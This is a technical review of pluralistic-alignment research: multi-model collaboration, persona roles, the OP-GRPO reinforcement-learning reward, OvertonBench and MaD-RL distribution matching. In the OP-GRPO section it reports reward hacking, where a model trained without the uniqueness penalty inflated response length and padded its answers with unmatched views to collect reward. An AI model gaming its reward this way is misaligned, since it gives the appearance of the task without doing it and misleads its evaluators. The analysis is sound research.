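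Base models without any help were closer still, and on both tasks they beat the post-trained models with Modular Pluralism in seven of eight cases. Modular Pluralism also raised the entropy of ChatGPT's answers from 0.32 to 1.06. As in the original tests, averaging over almost any six varied comments might have this effect.

### Are the community models to blame?

Shetty and colleagues suspect that the community models have too little to say about health. One of their examples is the situation "donating a kidney when i have only one". With prompting, the answer mentioned selflessness, the donor's own well-being, unequal access to care, and cultures or religions in which donation is taboo. With Modular Pluralism, it recommended medical advice and careful thought about health, law and ethics, without mentioning autonomy or religion. None of the six comments had mentioned them either, so the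 main model had nothing to pass on. (Neither answer, as printed, points out that this donor would be left with no kidneys at all, which value coverage does not penalise.)

Their coverage figures suggest a second bottleneck. Together, the six comments covered 47.8% of the listed values, well above the coverage of any final answer in the table. The final answers covered only 18.1% when ChatGPT was the main model. Some loss is inevitable because six comments contain far more sentences than one summary, but ChatGPT's answers left out at least three fifths of the values the comments covered. Shetty and colleagues observe that the main model favoured comments in certain positions in its prompt.

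Two attempted fixes made little difference. Replacing the political community models with cultural ones raised coverage from 15.2% to 17.6% for Llama 2 7B, from 23.8% to 25.1% for Llama 3 8B, and by less than a tenth of a point for Gemma. Replacing Llama 2 7B as the main model with a version specialised in mental health lowered Modular Pluralism's coverage from 15.2% to 12.0%, although it slightly helped the other three methods. The paper does not report the obvious experiment of training community models on what patients, nurses or religious groups write about health.

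In a third, more informative test, Shetty and colleagues gave Mistral-7B, the same kind of model the community models are built on, health-related roles through prompts alone. GPT-4o chose the most relevant roles for each situation from a pool of 60. Comments from six roles covered 44.2% of values and those from ten covered 49.4%, compared with 47.8% for the six community models. Fine-tuning on community texts therefore added little coverage beyond what role descriptions could provide.

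### Roles written for each case

Zhong, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare*, turned this idea into a full system called EthosAgents. It works in three steps:

1. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, reads the situation and invents six contrasting roles. Each has a name, a core value, an ethical framework, a right or duty, an emotion and a stake in the matter. One example is a "Public Health Steward" who values collective well-being, reasons as a utilitarian and speaks for public health systems.
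2. Qwen2.5-7B writes a moral comment of about 180 words from the standpoint of each role.
3. The main model summarises the comments, selects one, or averages its answers over them, as in Modular Pluralism.

The printed answers to one situation, refusing the COVID-19 vaccine for purely political reasons, differ a good deal:

| Method | Answer, condensed |
|---|---|
| Main model alone | Speaks in the first person as someone who has refused the vaccine, calls it unsafe and accepts the risk to others |
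| One community model | Calls refusal unnecessary and a danger to public health, and says the vaccine is well tested |
| Modular Pluralism | Grants a right to decide, warns of harm to others, recommends scientific evidence and leaves the choice to the individual |
| Roles | Lists six named standpoints, including libertarian, utilitarian, communitarian and care ethics, with a short judgement from each |

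All six standpoints in the last answer criticise the vaccine refusal, although this answer is the easiest to read as pluralistic. They use different moral terms but reach roughly the same verdict, and even the "Libertarian Resistor" concludes that the refusal risks harming others. Somebody who had refused the vaccine would not find their own reasons in the answer.

Roles covered more values than Modular Pluralism with all seven main models that Zhong and colleagues tested. The margin ranged from 1 point with Llama 3 8B to 22 points with Qwen2.5 7B, where roles covered 44.3%. Their comparison leaves out prompting, the strongest method in VITAL. Prompting covered more values than roles with four of the seven models (Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 13B and ChatGPT). With ChatGPT, prompting covered 32.2% and roles covered 21.1%.

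The design also suits the test, because the instructions for each comment call for two or three moral values and specific rights or duties, which are the same kinds of items in the benchmark's reference lists. With Qwen2.5 7B as the main model, prompting scored 34.4%, one role 38.0%, three roles 43.7% and six roles 44.3%. Since a single role already beat prompting, some of the gain came from comments that name values explicitly rather than from multiple perspectives.

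Zhong and colleagues' detailed figures don't support their claim to the best results on steering and distributions too. Over seven models and two steering tasks, roles beat Modular Pluralism in 11 of 14 comparisons but beat the plain model in only 3. ChatGPT's steering accuracy is 64.8% in the text, but the breakdown lists 49.9% on survey questions and 48.0% on values. With every model, roles came closer than Modular Pluralism to the distribution of poll answers but were further from the target distributions for moral dilemmas.

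Zhong and colleagues also reran Modular Pluralism on the general situations from its original test, with Llama 2 13B as the main model. Coverage was 22.2%, against 30.0% for roles. Feng and colleagues had reported 29.4% for Modular Pluralism with the same main model on essentially the same situations. If that figure is right, roles have almost no advantage here. The two health papers share authors, and if their set-up lowers Modular Pluralism's scores for some reason unrelated to health, VITAL may understate the system too.

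Newer main models have not changed the pattern much. *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) replaced the roles with a third source of comments. It picks six relevant values from a list of 31 and, for each comment, shifts a model's internal activations towards one of them. This covered more values than VITAL's prompting baseline on all seven shared main models. *VISPA* also retested the older systems on VITAL with Gemma-3-12B. Modular Pluralism covered 19.7% of values, the model alone 32.4% and roles 35.6%. When steered to a value, the model alone was right 72.5% of the time, compared with 46.2% for Modular Pluralism, 51.4% for roles and, at best, 63.1% for the new method.

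### Are simulated roles evidence about people?

The roles are less grounded in real communities than the community models, which learned from text that community members wrote. One language model generated the roles by predicting who might disagree, and they were not checked against data from patients or religious groups. Averaging over the roles is also a problem because no survey records what share of the public are "Biocentric Ecologists", one of the six roles in a printed example about HIV/AIDS and other infectious diseases. All six roles in that example answer that the diseases are a very big problem, whereas a real poll would almost certainly show some spread.

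*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test against real people in medicine. It gave 50 clinical dilemmas to 25 American physicians and to 12 frontier models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were told to answer as an experienced physician. In 24 of the cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. The models mentioned most of the relevant values on both sides, but 11 of the 12 typically made the same choice in all ten attempts at a case. How much a model's choices varied was essentially unrelated to how much the physicians disagreed (average correlation −0.005). The physicians were a convenience sample, mostly from academic centres. Six contrasting roles would produce more variety than one role repeated, but the instruction to contrast would determine how much, regardless of what doctors actually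 think.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found different faults in demographic roles. Four models answered survey questions as people with given characteristics, and none predicted individuals' answers better than the best simple statistical baseline. On values questions from 63 countries, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the baseline. They also exaggerated the differences between groups. Political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. Larger models did no better. A model playing a conservative or a Catholic may therefore exaggerate that group's views even when the average over all roles looks right.

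Chen and colleagues limit their claim to demographic prompts, and the roles in EthosAgents are richer, but more detail does not guarantee a closer match to people's real answers. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni (2026) gave two open models personas with several attributes and compared over 70,000 answers with American survey data. The personas did not clearly improve the overall match and often made it worse, with the largest distortions in a few questions and in underrepresented groups.

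A role can still raise a consideration that the main model would have missed, and a doctor or patient can judge it on its merits. But the evidence counts against using roles to estimate what a group believes or how many people agree. The literature review in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on survey data and basing simulated people on interviews both improve fidelity. However, both methods need data from real people, which EthosAgents was designed to work without.

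## OP-GRPO: training one model to state many views

Modular Pluralism and EthosAgents consult several models or roles for every question. A single model could instead learn to set out a range of views. Ordinary post-training already encourages this to some extent, since Lake and colleagues found that chat models often combine both sides of a contested question in one answer. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) introduces OP-GRPO, which trains for it directly by rewarding a response for each view it states from a reference list, with a smaller reward for not repeating itself. The trained model should then show Overton pluralism without being asked for several perspectives.

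An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way easily beats GPT-5.4 on a test drawn from the same dataset as the training data. On questions whose reference answers are real people's opinions, it does no better than GPT-5.4, though it still improves on its untrained version. Much of the difference between these results comes from what the reference lists contain and what the reward leaves out.

### Cleaning the reference views

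Fu and colleagues took their lists from ValuePrism, a dataset of values, rights and duties that bear on about 31,000 everyday situations. An OpenAI model wrote the entries, and people then reviewed them. Each entry became one sentence that names a perspective, such as personal freedom, and explains it.

Values, rights and duties overlap, so more than half of the lists made some point twice. For example, a legal and a moral entry might both say that an act violates someone's property rights. A model rewarded for matching such a list could earn credit for repeating itself. The researchers cleaned the lists in three steps:

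1. A small sentence-similarity model flagged every pair of views in a list whose similarity exceeded 0.65, where 1 is the maximum.
2. Qwen3-14B judged each flagged pair three times. If it called the two views equivalent at least twice, the researchers deleted one of them.
3. They dropped the 247 situations that had only one or two views left. For the 3,284 with three or four, Qwen3-14B wrote new views to bring the total to five, and human annotators reviewed and lightly edited these.

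This left 30,781 situations with at least five views each. The share of lists without repetition rose from 48.0% to 90.8%, but the researchers measured this with a similar filter, which would miss the same duplicates. Qwen3-14B's judgements were about 90% accurate on 100 pairs the researchers labelled by hand.

### Deciding whether a response states a view

During training, computing the reward requires repeatedly checking whether a sentence from the model expresses a view on the list. Fu and colleagues use a sentence-embedding model, which turns each sentence into a vector and compares the vectors' directions. An off-the-shelf model measures general similarity, which is not quite the same as expressing the same view, so they fine-tuned one on 15,328 triplets. Each triplet consists of a view, a sentence that makes the same point and a sentence that makes a different one.

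Similarity alone isn't enough, because one vague sentence can resemble several reference views, and several paraphrases can resemble the same one. The reward therefore lets each sentence match at most one reference view, and each reference view at most one sentence. The algorithm discards all similarities below 0.70, matches the most similar remaining pair, removes both members and repeats until no pairs are left. (It also checks that each member of the pair is the other's best match, but the most similar pair overall always passes this check.)

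This procedure can undercount. Suppose sentence 1 has a similarity of 0.90 to view A and 0.85 to view B, while sentence 2 has 0.88 to A and 0.60 to B. The algorithm matches sentence 1 with A, which leaves sentence 2 unmatched. Matching sentence 1 with B and sentence 2 with A would have covered both views.

To test the matcher, the researchers paraphrased reference views by hand and counted a case as correct only if every view was matched to its correct counterpart. The fine-tuned model with one-to-one matching was correct in 94% of cases. The original similarity model scored 91% with one-to-one matching and 73% without it. The best language-model judge, Qwen3-8B, scored 82% and took about 16 times as long. The 94% figure is slightly inflated because the researchers chose the 0.70 threshold using scores on this same test. Careful paraphrases are also easier to match than the views a model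 writes during training.

### Warm-up, training and the reward

In the first stage of training, the model learns to imitate 16,000 example responses that Qwen3-14B wrote based on the reference views. Each example lists the core perspectives, one sentence per view, and then summarizes them in ordinary prose. In the second stage, GRPO trains the model on 12,000 situations, sampling several responses to each and reinforcing those that score above the group's average.

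The coverage reward depends on the share of reference views that the list of core perspectives matches:

| Share of reference views matched | Coverage reward |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Below 20% | 0.3 |
| 20% to below 40% | 0.6 |
| 40% to below 60% | 0.9 |
| 60% to below 80% | 1.2 |
| 80% or more | 1.5 |

The uniqueness reward depends on the share of views in a response that don't repeat another view. It is 0.3 if no view repeats another, 0.2 if the share is above 80%, 0.1 if it is above 60%, and 0 otherwise. The maximum coverage reward is therefore five times the maximum uniqueness reward. Responses with the right structure also earn a format reward. Malformed or repetitive responses lose the format reward and incur a penalty.

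The table shows how an invented response would be scored on the question of whether a city should ban cars from its centre. The example assumes a reference list of five views: public health, shopkeepers' livelihoods, personal freedom, access for disabled people and fairness to commuters.

| View in the response | Closest reference view | Similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner air would protect residents' health | Public health | 0.91 | Match |
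| Fewer fumes would mean fewer sick children | Public health | 0.84 | No match, because public health already has a partner |
| Shops could lose customers | Shopkeepers' livelihoods | 0.88 | Match |
| People should be free to drive where they like | Personal freedom | 0.86 | Match |
| Tourists would find the city prettier | Shopkeepers' livelihoods | 0.52 | No match, because the similarity is below 0.70 |

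The response matches three of the five reference views, so its coverage is 60%, which earns 1.2. One of its five views repeats another, so its uniqueness is 80%, which earns 0.1. The total is 1.3, plus the format reward. Replacing the sentence about sick children with one about disabled people would raise coverage to 80% and uniqueness to 100%, for the maximum of 1.8.

The revised response would still leave out commuters, but including them would not increase its reward. A model can always omit one view in five, or two in ten, without losing reward, and it has no incentive to keep the views that other responses usually miss. The sentence about tourists isn't penalized either. Irrelevant views can even increase the reward. If the original response added another irrelevant but distinct view, only one view in six would be a repetition, and the uniqueness reward would rise from 0.1 to 0.2.

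### Results on ValuePrism situations

The main test uses ValuePrism situations that each have at least five reference views, and some have more than ten. An entailment model estimates the probability that a response expresses a reference view, and the entailment score is the average of these probabilities, in percent. Below, "neutral prompt" means a request for a one-paragraph analysis of the topic, and "prompted" means a request for several perspectives.

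| System | Five views | More than ten views | Average over all list lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, neutral prompt | 31.0 | 17.6 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 36.6 | 24.3 | 27.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, prompted | 39.2 | 30.2 | 34.0 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 44.8 | 35.0 | 39.2 |
| Modular Pluralism with Qwen3-14B | 42.7 | 37.7 | 39.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, OP-GRPO | 54.6 | 45.1 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, OP-GRPO | 57.8 | 44.9 | 47.2 |

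OP-GRPO more than doubles Qwen3-8B's score relative to the neutral prompt, and the trained 3-billion-parameter model does almost as well as the 8-billion one. Length doesn't explain these gains, though it might explain the differences on VITAL. The trained Qwen2.5-3B's summaries average 327 tokens, against 784 for Modular Pluralism and 897 for GPT-OSS-20B. The 327 tokens exclude the list of core perspectives, which the model also has to write. With the test prompts translated into Chinese, the trained Qwen2.5-3B still outscored the prompted version on lists of five views, 59.1 to 36.8.

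The prompts make the comparison less impressive than it looks. The request for several perspectives suggested historical, technical, ethical, social, economic and future-oriented ones, and asked for well-developed paragraphs. The reference lists contain values, rights and duties, so a good paragraph on the history of an issue may score no points. The trained models had seen thousands of lists like these. Including a few in GPT-5.4's prompt would have better shown how much reinforcement learning adds.

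The results also depend on the entailment model. Fu and colleagues repeated the test with two others and report that OP-GRPO consistently beat Modular Pluralism. But with one of them, Modular Pluralism averaged 26.0 on lists of ten views, compared with 25.8 for the trained Qwen2.5-3B and 24.0 for the trained Qwen2.5-1.5B. On lists of five views, the trained models clearly outscored Modular Pluralism with both entailment models.

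GPT-5.4 rated the trained Qwen3-8B's responses 4.73 out of 5 for general quality and its own responses 4.58. The five criteria include clarity and factuality, but none concerns pluralism, so the ratings are evidence that training did not reduce the general quality of the responses.

### Which parts of the reward matter

The researchers retrained Qwen2.5-3B with parts of the reward removed or reweighted.

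| Reward used in training | Score, five views | Score, ten views |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 54.6 | 42.3 |
| Original similarity model instead of the fine-tuned one | 42.0 | 36.0 |
| No one-to-one matching | 39.4 | 29.8 |
| Neither | 30.1 | 25.2 |
| Coverage and uniqueness weighted 3 to 1 | 48.8 | 37.1 |
| Coverage and uniqueness weighted 1 to 1 | 43.7 | 32.0 |
| No uniqueness reward | 53.9 | 42.1 |

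One-to-one matching matters most, as the trained model loses 15 points on lists of five views without it. Without the fine-tuned similarity model, it loses almost 13. The second loss is surprisingly large, since fine-tuning raised the matcher's accuracy on hand-written paraphrases only from 91% to 94%. This is probably because reinforcement learning steers a model towards outputs that its reward overrates, so an error that is rare among ordinary sentences can become common in training.

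The main comparison doesn't include a model trained only with the warm-up, which would already have learned the format and style of the reference views. These results partly fill that gap. If the version with neither component had the same warm-up, its score of 30.1 suggests that imitation accounts for only part of the gain. But a bad reward might have undone some of what that version learned from imitation, so the score may understate how much imitation contributes.

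More weight on uniqueness hardly helps. With the 5 to 1 ratio, the uniqueness score on lists of five views is already 97.7%. Equal weights raise it to 99.0% but lower coverage by 11 points, presumably because a model can avoid repetition by saying less.

### Longer responses without the uniqueness reward

Removing the uniqueness reward barely changes the entailment score, but it leads the model to write longer responses. For about the first 20 training steps, responses were of similar length with and without this reward. After that, they kept getting longer without the reward, but settled into a stable range with it. Fu and colleagues call this growth in length reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward is supposed to measure.

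Every extra sentence is another chance to match a reference view, and a failed attempt carries no penalty. Suppose each extra sentence has a 10% chance of matching a view that the response has missed. Ten more sentences would add about one match on average, and on a list of five views one match is usually worth 0.3. The test scores support the charge of hacking, because the model trained without the uniqueness reward covered no more views than the model trained with it (53.9 against 54.6).

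The uniqueness reward makes longer lists riskier, since a new sentence may repeat an old one, but the deterrent is weak. One extra step of coverage adds 0.3 to the reward, the same as perfect uniqueness, so a model could lose the whole uniqueness reward for one more match and break even.

The uniqueness reward also penalises only one kind of padding, repetition. Even without this reward, the uniqueness score was 91.4% on lists of five views, so repetition probably accounts for only part of the growth. The rest may have been distinct points that matched no reference view, or longer explanations of the same points, neither of which reduces the uniqueness reward.

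The coverage reward also doesn't score the summary, which is the part meant for the reader. The summary's entailment score still rose during training while its length stayed stable, so the improvement in the list carries over to the summary, though not always completely. One printed response, about stealing from a corrupt government to repay the people it robbed, lists 13 perspectives, but its summary leaves out one of them, equality. The list also has separate entries for the rule of law and the duty to uphold the law, so some overlap survives both the cleaning and the uniqueness reward.

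### OvertonBench: do people feel represented?

The ValuePrism test doesn't ask anyone whether a response represents them. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, built a benchmark called OvertonBench around that question. They recruited 1,208 people in the United States, matching the population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. The benchmark has 60 questions, of which 15 are political and 45 concern everyday values, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age. For each of three questions, a participant did the following:

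1. They wrote a short statement of their own view.
2. They read responses from eight language models and rated from 1 to 5 how well each one represented that view.
3. They voted on whether they agreed with at least ten statements, mostly by other participants.

An algorithm then grouped people who had voted alike. A response covers a group if the group's members rate it at least 4 on average, and the model's score is the share of groups covered, averaged over questions. The views therefore come from the participants' votes, not from a list written in advance. Poole-Dayan, the first author, had first tried entailment models, but they broke down on longer texts and on sentences with several claims, which is a reason for caution about OP-GRPO's main results too.

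A poster for the benchmark by Poole-Dayan and colleagues illustrates the score with a question about regulating carbon emissions. Of 60 participants, 49 want strict rules, 8 want companies to be free to emit and 3 want a balance. OpenAI's o4-mini gives a response that covers only the group of 49, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick gives one that covers only the group of 3, so each scores 0.33. A weighted version counts people instead of groups, and the scores become 0.82 and 0.05.

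The full paper's figures for this question imply a fourth group with a single member, which would reduce both unweighted scores to 0.25. One person can therefore count as much as 49 people. On a question about firing government workers, the algorithm sorted roughly 60 people into 19 groups, so many of these "viewpoints" must be based on one or two ratings. Still, the groups are not arbitrary, because in groups with more than one member, people approved of 85% of the statements by others in their own group and 49% of those by people outside it.

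After adjusting for differences between questions, the eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.42. DeepSeek V3 came first and Gemma 3 last, and only Gemma differed significantly from the average. Covering exactly one group per question would score 0.17. On the weighted score, covering only the largest group would score 0.52, and only DeepSeek V3 beat this, at 0.53. On the political questions, o4-mini was best and DeepSeek V3 worst, but on the everyday ones DeepSeek V3 was best and o4-mini second from last.

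If a group counts as covered whenever at least one of the eight responses covers it, the score rises to 0.69. This suggests that different models serve different people, which is encouraging for multi-model collaboration. But a person who gave one response a 5 might not give a 5 to a long text that combines all eight.

Collecting new ratings for every new model is expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict them. They gave it a participant's written view and that person's ratings of other responses to the same question. Scores based on its predictions ranked the models much as human ratings did, with a correlation of 0.88. This check covered only the 15 political questions. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.66 points on average, barely better than the 0.70 from averaging the person's other ratings.

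### How OP-GRPO does on an adjusted OvertonBench

Fu and colleagues tested their models on all 60 questions, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge in place of human raters. Under the original prompt, the judge decides whether the whole response represents the person, and they argue that this often favours a response with one stance over one that presents several. They instead had the judge decide whether the response contains at least one clear perspective that matches the person's view.

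| System | Everyday values | Political | All 60 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 0.462 | 0.376 | 0.441 |
| Qwen3-8B, OP-GRPO | 0.449 | 0.363 | 0.428 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, OP-GRPO | 0.436 | 0.387 | 0.424 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, prompted | 0.451 | 0.329 | 0.421 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, prompted | 0.411 | 0.343 | 0.394 |
| Modular Pluralism | 0.412 | 0.318 | 0.389 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, OP-GRPO | 0.388 | 0.273 | 0.359 |
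| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 0.361 | 0.265 | 0.337 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 0.349 | 0.258 | 0.326 |

OP-GRPO improves every model it trains, so the models have learned something more general than how to match ValuePrism's lists. Qwen3-8B gains 0.09 over its prompted version, but that version scores oddly low, well below the much smaller Llama. The two 3-billion-parameter models gain only about 0.03 each.

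The trained models lose their lead over larger systems on these questions. GPT-5.4 was 8 points behind the trained Qwen3-8B on the ValuePrism test but is slightly ahead here. The difference of 0.013 could easily be chance, because the human study used the same number of questions and had a margin of error of 0.03 to 0.04 on a model's distance from the average. The reversal is clearer for the trained Qwen2.5-3B, which scores below both GPT-OSS-20B and Modular Pluralism here, although it beat them by 37% and 19% on the ValuePrism test, results highlighted in the abstract.

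These scores aren't comparable with the 0.35 to 0.42 from human ratings, because a response can contain a person's view without making that person feel represented. The new judge also gets less information, since its prompt contains the question, the person's written view and the response, but not the person's ratings of other responses. In an OvertonBench pilot study, Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by 0.94 points on average when it had only the written view, and by 0.64 when it also had those ratings. Fu and colleagues don't report checking the new prompt against human ratings.

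Their change is well justified, though. Overton pluralism requires a response to contain everybody's view, so it makes no sense to penalize one for containing other people's. But if people do prefer responses that take their side, a response that covers every view might satisfy few of them. We don't know whether a shopkeeper who opposes the car ban would feel represented by one fair sentence in a list of ten, because no one has yet asked people to rate how well represented they feel by OP-GRPO's responses.

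### Coverage and validity

OP-GRPO rewards coverage but not validity, the share of the stated views that people support. Wu and Bodhwani count a view as supported if people in the reference population hold it or regard it as defensible. Suppose people support five views on a question. A response that states those five and 15 others has a coverage of 100% and a validity of 25%. OP-GRPO would give it the same reward as a response with only those five, provided that all 20 views were distinct.

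This happens in one of the printed responses, about someone who plays video games at work when there is nothing to do. The reference list has five views, but the response gives ten, so at least half of them match no reference view. The ten include a right to privacy and a duty to contribute to society, which sound more like ValuePrism's categories than like anything people would say about the case. The response never mentions that the employer is paying for the time.

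A developer could add a validity reward that penalizes views matching no reference. But if the reference list is incomplete, the penalty would teach the model to leave out widely held views that the list lacks. Rewarding coverage alone is also a mistake, but a safer one in that case. A validity reward needs references that come from people and are reasonably complete.

ValuePrism's lists fall short of that. A language model wrote them and human reviewers could only assess what it had written, though Fu and colleagues call them human perspectives. Poole-Dayan and colleagues describe the dataset as not grounded in real human data, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that it may favour the values of majority groups. Wu and Bodhwani count OP-GRPO among the four works on Overton pluralism that have an empirical human reference, but that classification fits the OvertonBench test better than it fits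 the training data.

The main test is also easier because its material comes from ValuePrism, the same dataset used for the warm-up, the similarity model and the reward. A trained model can therefore do well by learning which values, rights and duties ValuePrism tends to list. In OvertonBench, participants mostly state positions, such as support for strict carbon rules. A response can mention health, freedom and fairness without stating a participant's position, which may be one reason the gains shrink on this benchmark.

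Newer evaluations start from what people write. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) breaks crowd responses into separate claims and measures how many of those claims a model covers. Coverage fell when the user revealed a belief, apparently because of sycophancy. OP-GRPO's training prompt reveals no such belief, so a user who begins with "as a committed cyclist" might get a narrower answer than the test scores suggest. *Where Models Concentrate and Humans Spread* (2026) estimates the space of legitimate human responses from a sample, without fixing groups or values in advance. It then checks which parts of this space a model reaches and whether its outputs are plausible.

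### What a list doesn't say about support

A response can have perfect coverage and validity without saying how many people hold each view. In the carbon example, a reply that "some" want strict rules, "others" want none and "others still" want a balance would cover all three groups. But a reader couldn't tell that the groups have 49, 8 and 3 members, and might reasonably conclude that opinion is evenly divided. The weighted OvertonBench score doesn't solve this, because a response scores higher for covering large groups but not for saying that they are large.

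OP-GRPO's outputs have the same limitation. In the video game example, the summary gives about one sentence to each of its ten perspectives, using phrases such as "some may argue". This works for helping someone think through a decision, because an argument can be good even if few people make it, but it's a poor guide to public opinion. The reward could not easily teach the model to show how common each view is, because the reference lists don't include that information.

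## Reinforcement learning towards the distribution of human answers

OP-GRPO's lists don't show how common each view is. A model with distributional pluralism shows this across many answers, by giving each view as often as people hold it. Modular Pluralism aims for this by averaging over community models, and the calibrated ensemble by sampling among separately trained policies. Reinforcement learning can also train a single policy to match how often people give each answer, but the reward for an answer then has to depend on how often the policy already gives it.

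### Why a fixed reward favours one answer

Take the car ban again, with its 50/30/20 split between a full ban, a ban with exemptions and no ban. An obvious reward would be one point whenever the policy's answer matches that of a randomly chosen person. A policy that always answers "full ban" earns 0.5 on average. A policy that answers in the right proportions earns only

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

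So this reward favours giving the most common answer every time, even though the data contain the correct shares.

The KL penalty doesn't prevent this when β is small relative to the gap between the best two rewards, and *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that a penalty based on Jensen-Shannon divergence doesn't either. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that policies often collapse even when several outputs earn the same reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests this happens because a network can easily learn to repeat one valid output but may be unable to represent the ideal spread over all of them.

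A fixed reward of β times the logarithm of each answer's human share also fails. The exact solution to the RLHF objective is then proportional to the reference policy's probability times the human share. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (Mohri, Schneider and Wu, 2026) proves a general result that includes this case. If the reference policy splits 80/15/5 on the car ban, training would move it to about 88/10/2, further from the public's split than where it started. Training would match the human shares only if the reference policy gave every answer the same probability.

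### The signed gap

Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026), in *MaD-RL*, a September 2026 paper from Meta, describe a reward that changes as the policy changes. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, and a classifier assigns each response to a category. Each response then earns

reward = target share of its category − share of its category in the group

The formula comes from the squared error between the policy's probabilities q and the target shares p:

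error = ½ × sum over categories of (q − p)²

Slightly raising a category's probability q changes the error at a rate of q − p, so p − q measures how much the change would help. A policy-gradient update raises the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to its reward, and the policy samples each category with probability q. Since q times the gradient of log q is the gradient of q, using p − q as the reward makes the average update the sum over categories of (p − q) × gradient of q, which is the direction in which the error falls fastest. The policy's true probabilities are unknown, so training estimates them from each category's share of the group.

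Suppose ten responses about the car ban split 8, 2 and 0:

| Answer | Target | Share of samples | Reward | Reward minus group mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 50% | 80% | −0.3 | −0.08 |
| Exemptions | 30% | 20% | +0.1 | +0.32 |
| No ban | 20% | 0% | none | none |

Training makes "full ban" less probable and "exemptions" more probable. "No ban" is the answer furthest below its target, but it gets no direct reinforcement because no response in the group gives it. If the policy gives "no ban" a probability of 2%, about 82% of groups of ten responses won't include it. If all ten responses are "full ban", each gets a reward of −0.5, and subtracting the mean leaves no signal.

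GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages no longer reflect how large the error is. A perfectly calibrated policy produces a 6/3/1 split almost as often as an exact 5/3/2 split (7% against 9%). After the division, the 6/3/1 group's advantages are −0.75, +0.75 and +2.24, at least as large in magnitude as the −0.5 and +2 of the badly skewed group.

Each response also counts towards its own category's share, which adds a further bias. If we ignore the division and the KL penalty, algebra shows that groups of ten would pull the policy towards about 54/29/17 instead of 50/30/20. With three possible answers, an answer with a target below about 7% would disappear. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) uses nearly the same reward but compares each response only with the others in its group, and skips the division. The policy then settles at about 52/30/18. The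 remaining bias comes from subtracting the mean and shrinks in larger groups; the paper uses groups of 64.

Kulkarni and colleagues also derive rewards from other measures of distance. One is forward KL divergence, which gives a reward of (target share / sampled share) − 1. If an answer has a target share of 20% but appears only once in a group of 50 responses, its reward is +0.18 under the signed gap and +9 under forward KL. The forward KL reward therefore corrects rare answers much more strongly, provided they appear at all.

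### Pooling counts and adding correctness

A group of 10 or 16 responses gives a noisy estimate of the policy's frequencies. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest pooling the counts from all the prompts in a batch when the aim is to match a target over a whole set of prompts. The reward formula stays the same.

Pooling responses across prompts makes sense only if the categories mean the same thing for every prompt, and "yes" and "no" mean different things for different survey questions. Pooling can also hide errors that cancel out. If the target for each prompt is an even split between A and B, and the policy always answers A to one prompt and B to another, the pooled shares match the target even though neither prompt ever gets both answers. Pooling also doesn't help when a prompt's responses all fall in one category, because they all get the same reward and GRPO subtracts it, leaving them with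 zero advantage.

Many tasks also have right and wrong answers. The additive version of MaD-RL combines the two aims as

α × correctness + (1 − α) × signed gap

with correctness equal to 1 or 0. At α = 0.8, a correct response from a category with a gap of −0.3 earns 0.74, and a wrong response from a category with a gap of +0.1 earns 0.02. Correctness dominates, and the gap mainly decides between correct responses. The alternative, gated version is correctness × (1 + λ × signed gap), where λ sets the strength of the adjustment. Wrong responses then earn nothing, whatever their category.

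### Languages, not values

The experiments in *MaD-RL* use categories unrelated to human values or opinions. In the simplest experiment, the categories are five answers to a general-knowledge prompt, such as the names of the oceans. In the others, they are the language of a solution to a maths problem (English, Chinese, Spanish, Hindi or French) and the programming language of a piece of code (Python, C++, Java, Go or JavaScript). The targets are also artificial. One gives each category 20%, and the other gives three categories a third each and the remaining two nothing.

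The model, Qwen3-4B, wrote almost all its solutions in English or Python by default. Supervised training first taught it to use all five languages. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correctness then concentrated the solutions again, in Chinese on the grade-school maths problems of GSM8K, in Spanish on the competition problems of MATH and in Python on CodeContests. Every MaD-RL configuration with the uniform target stayed closer to an even split between the languages than the best of these runs.

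The table shows the median Jensen-Shannon divergence from the target that excludes two languages, where lower is better. The accuracy range covers all four distance measures and both targets.

| Dataset | Signed gap | Reverse KL | Accuracy with MaD-RL | Accuracy, correctness only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.022 | 0.006 | 80–84% | 87% |
| MATH | 0.029 | 0.007 | 38–45% | 47% |
| CodeContests | 0.095 | 0.006 | 32–35% | 38% |

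The signed gap, the simplest of the four rewards, had the worst fit on all three datasets, though all four rewards fitted the uniform maths targets closely. The targets partly cause the loss of accuracy, because the programming target that excludes Python and C++ rules out the languages in which the model codes best.

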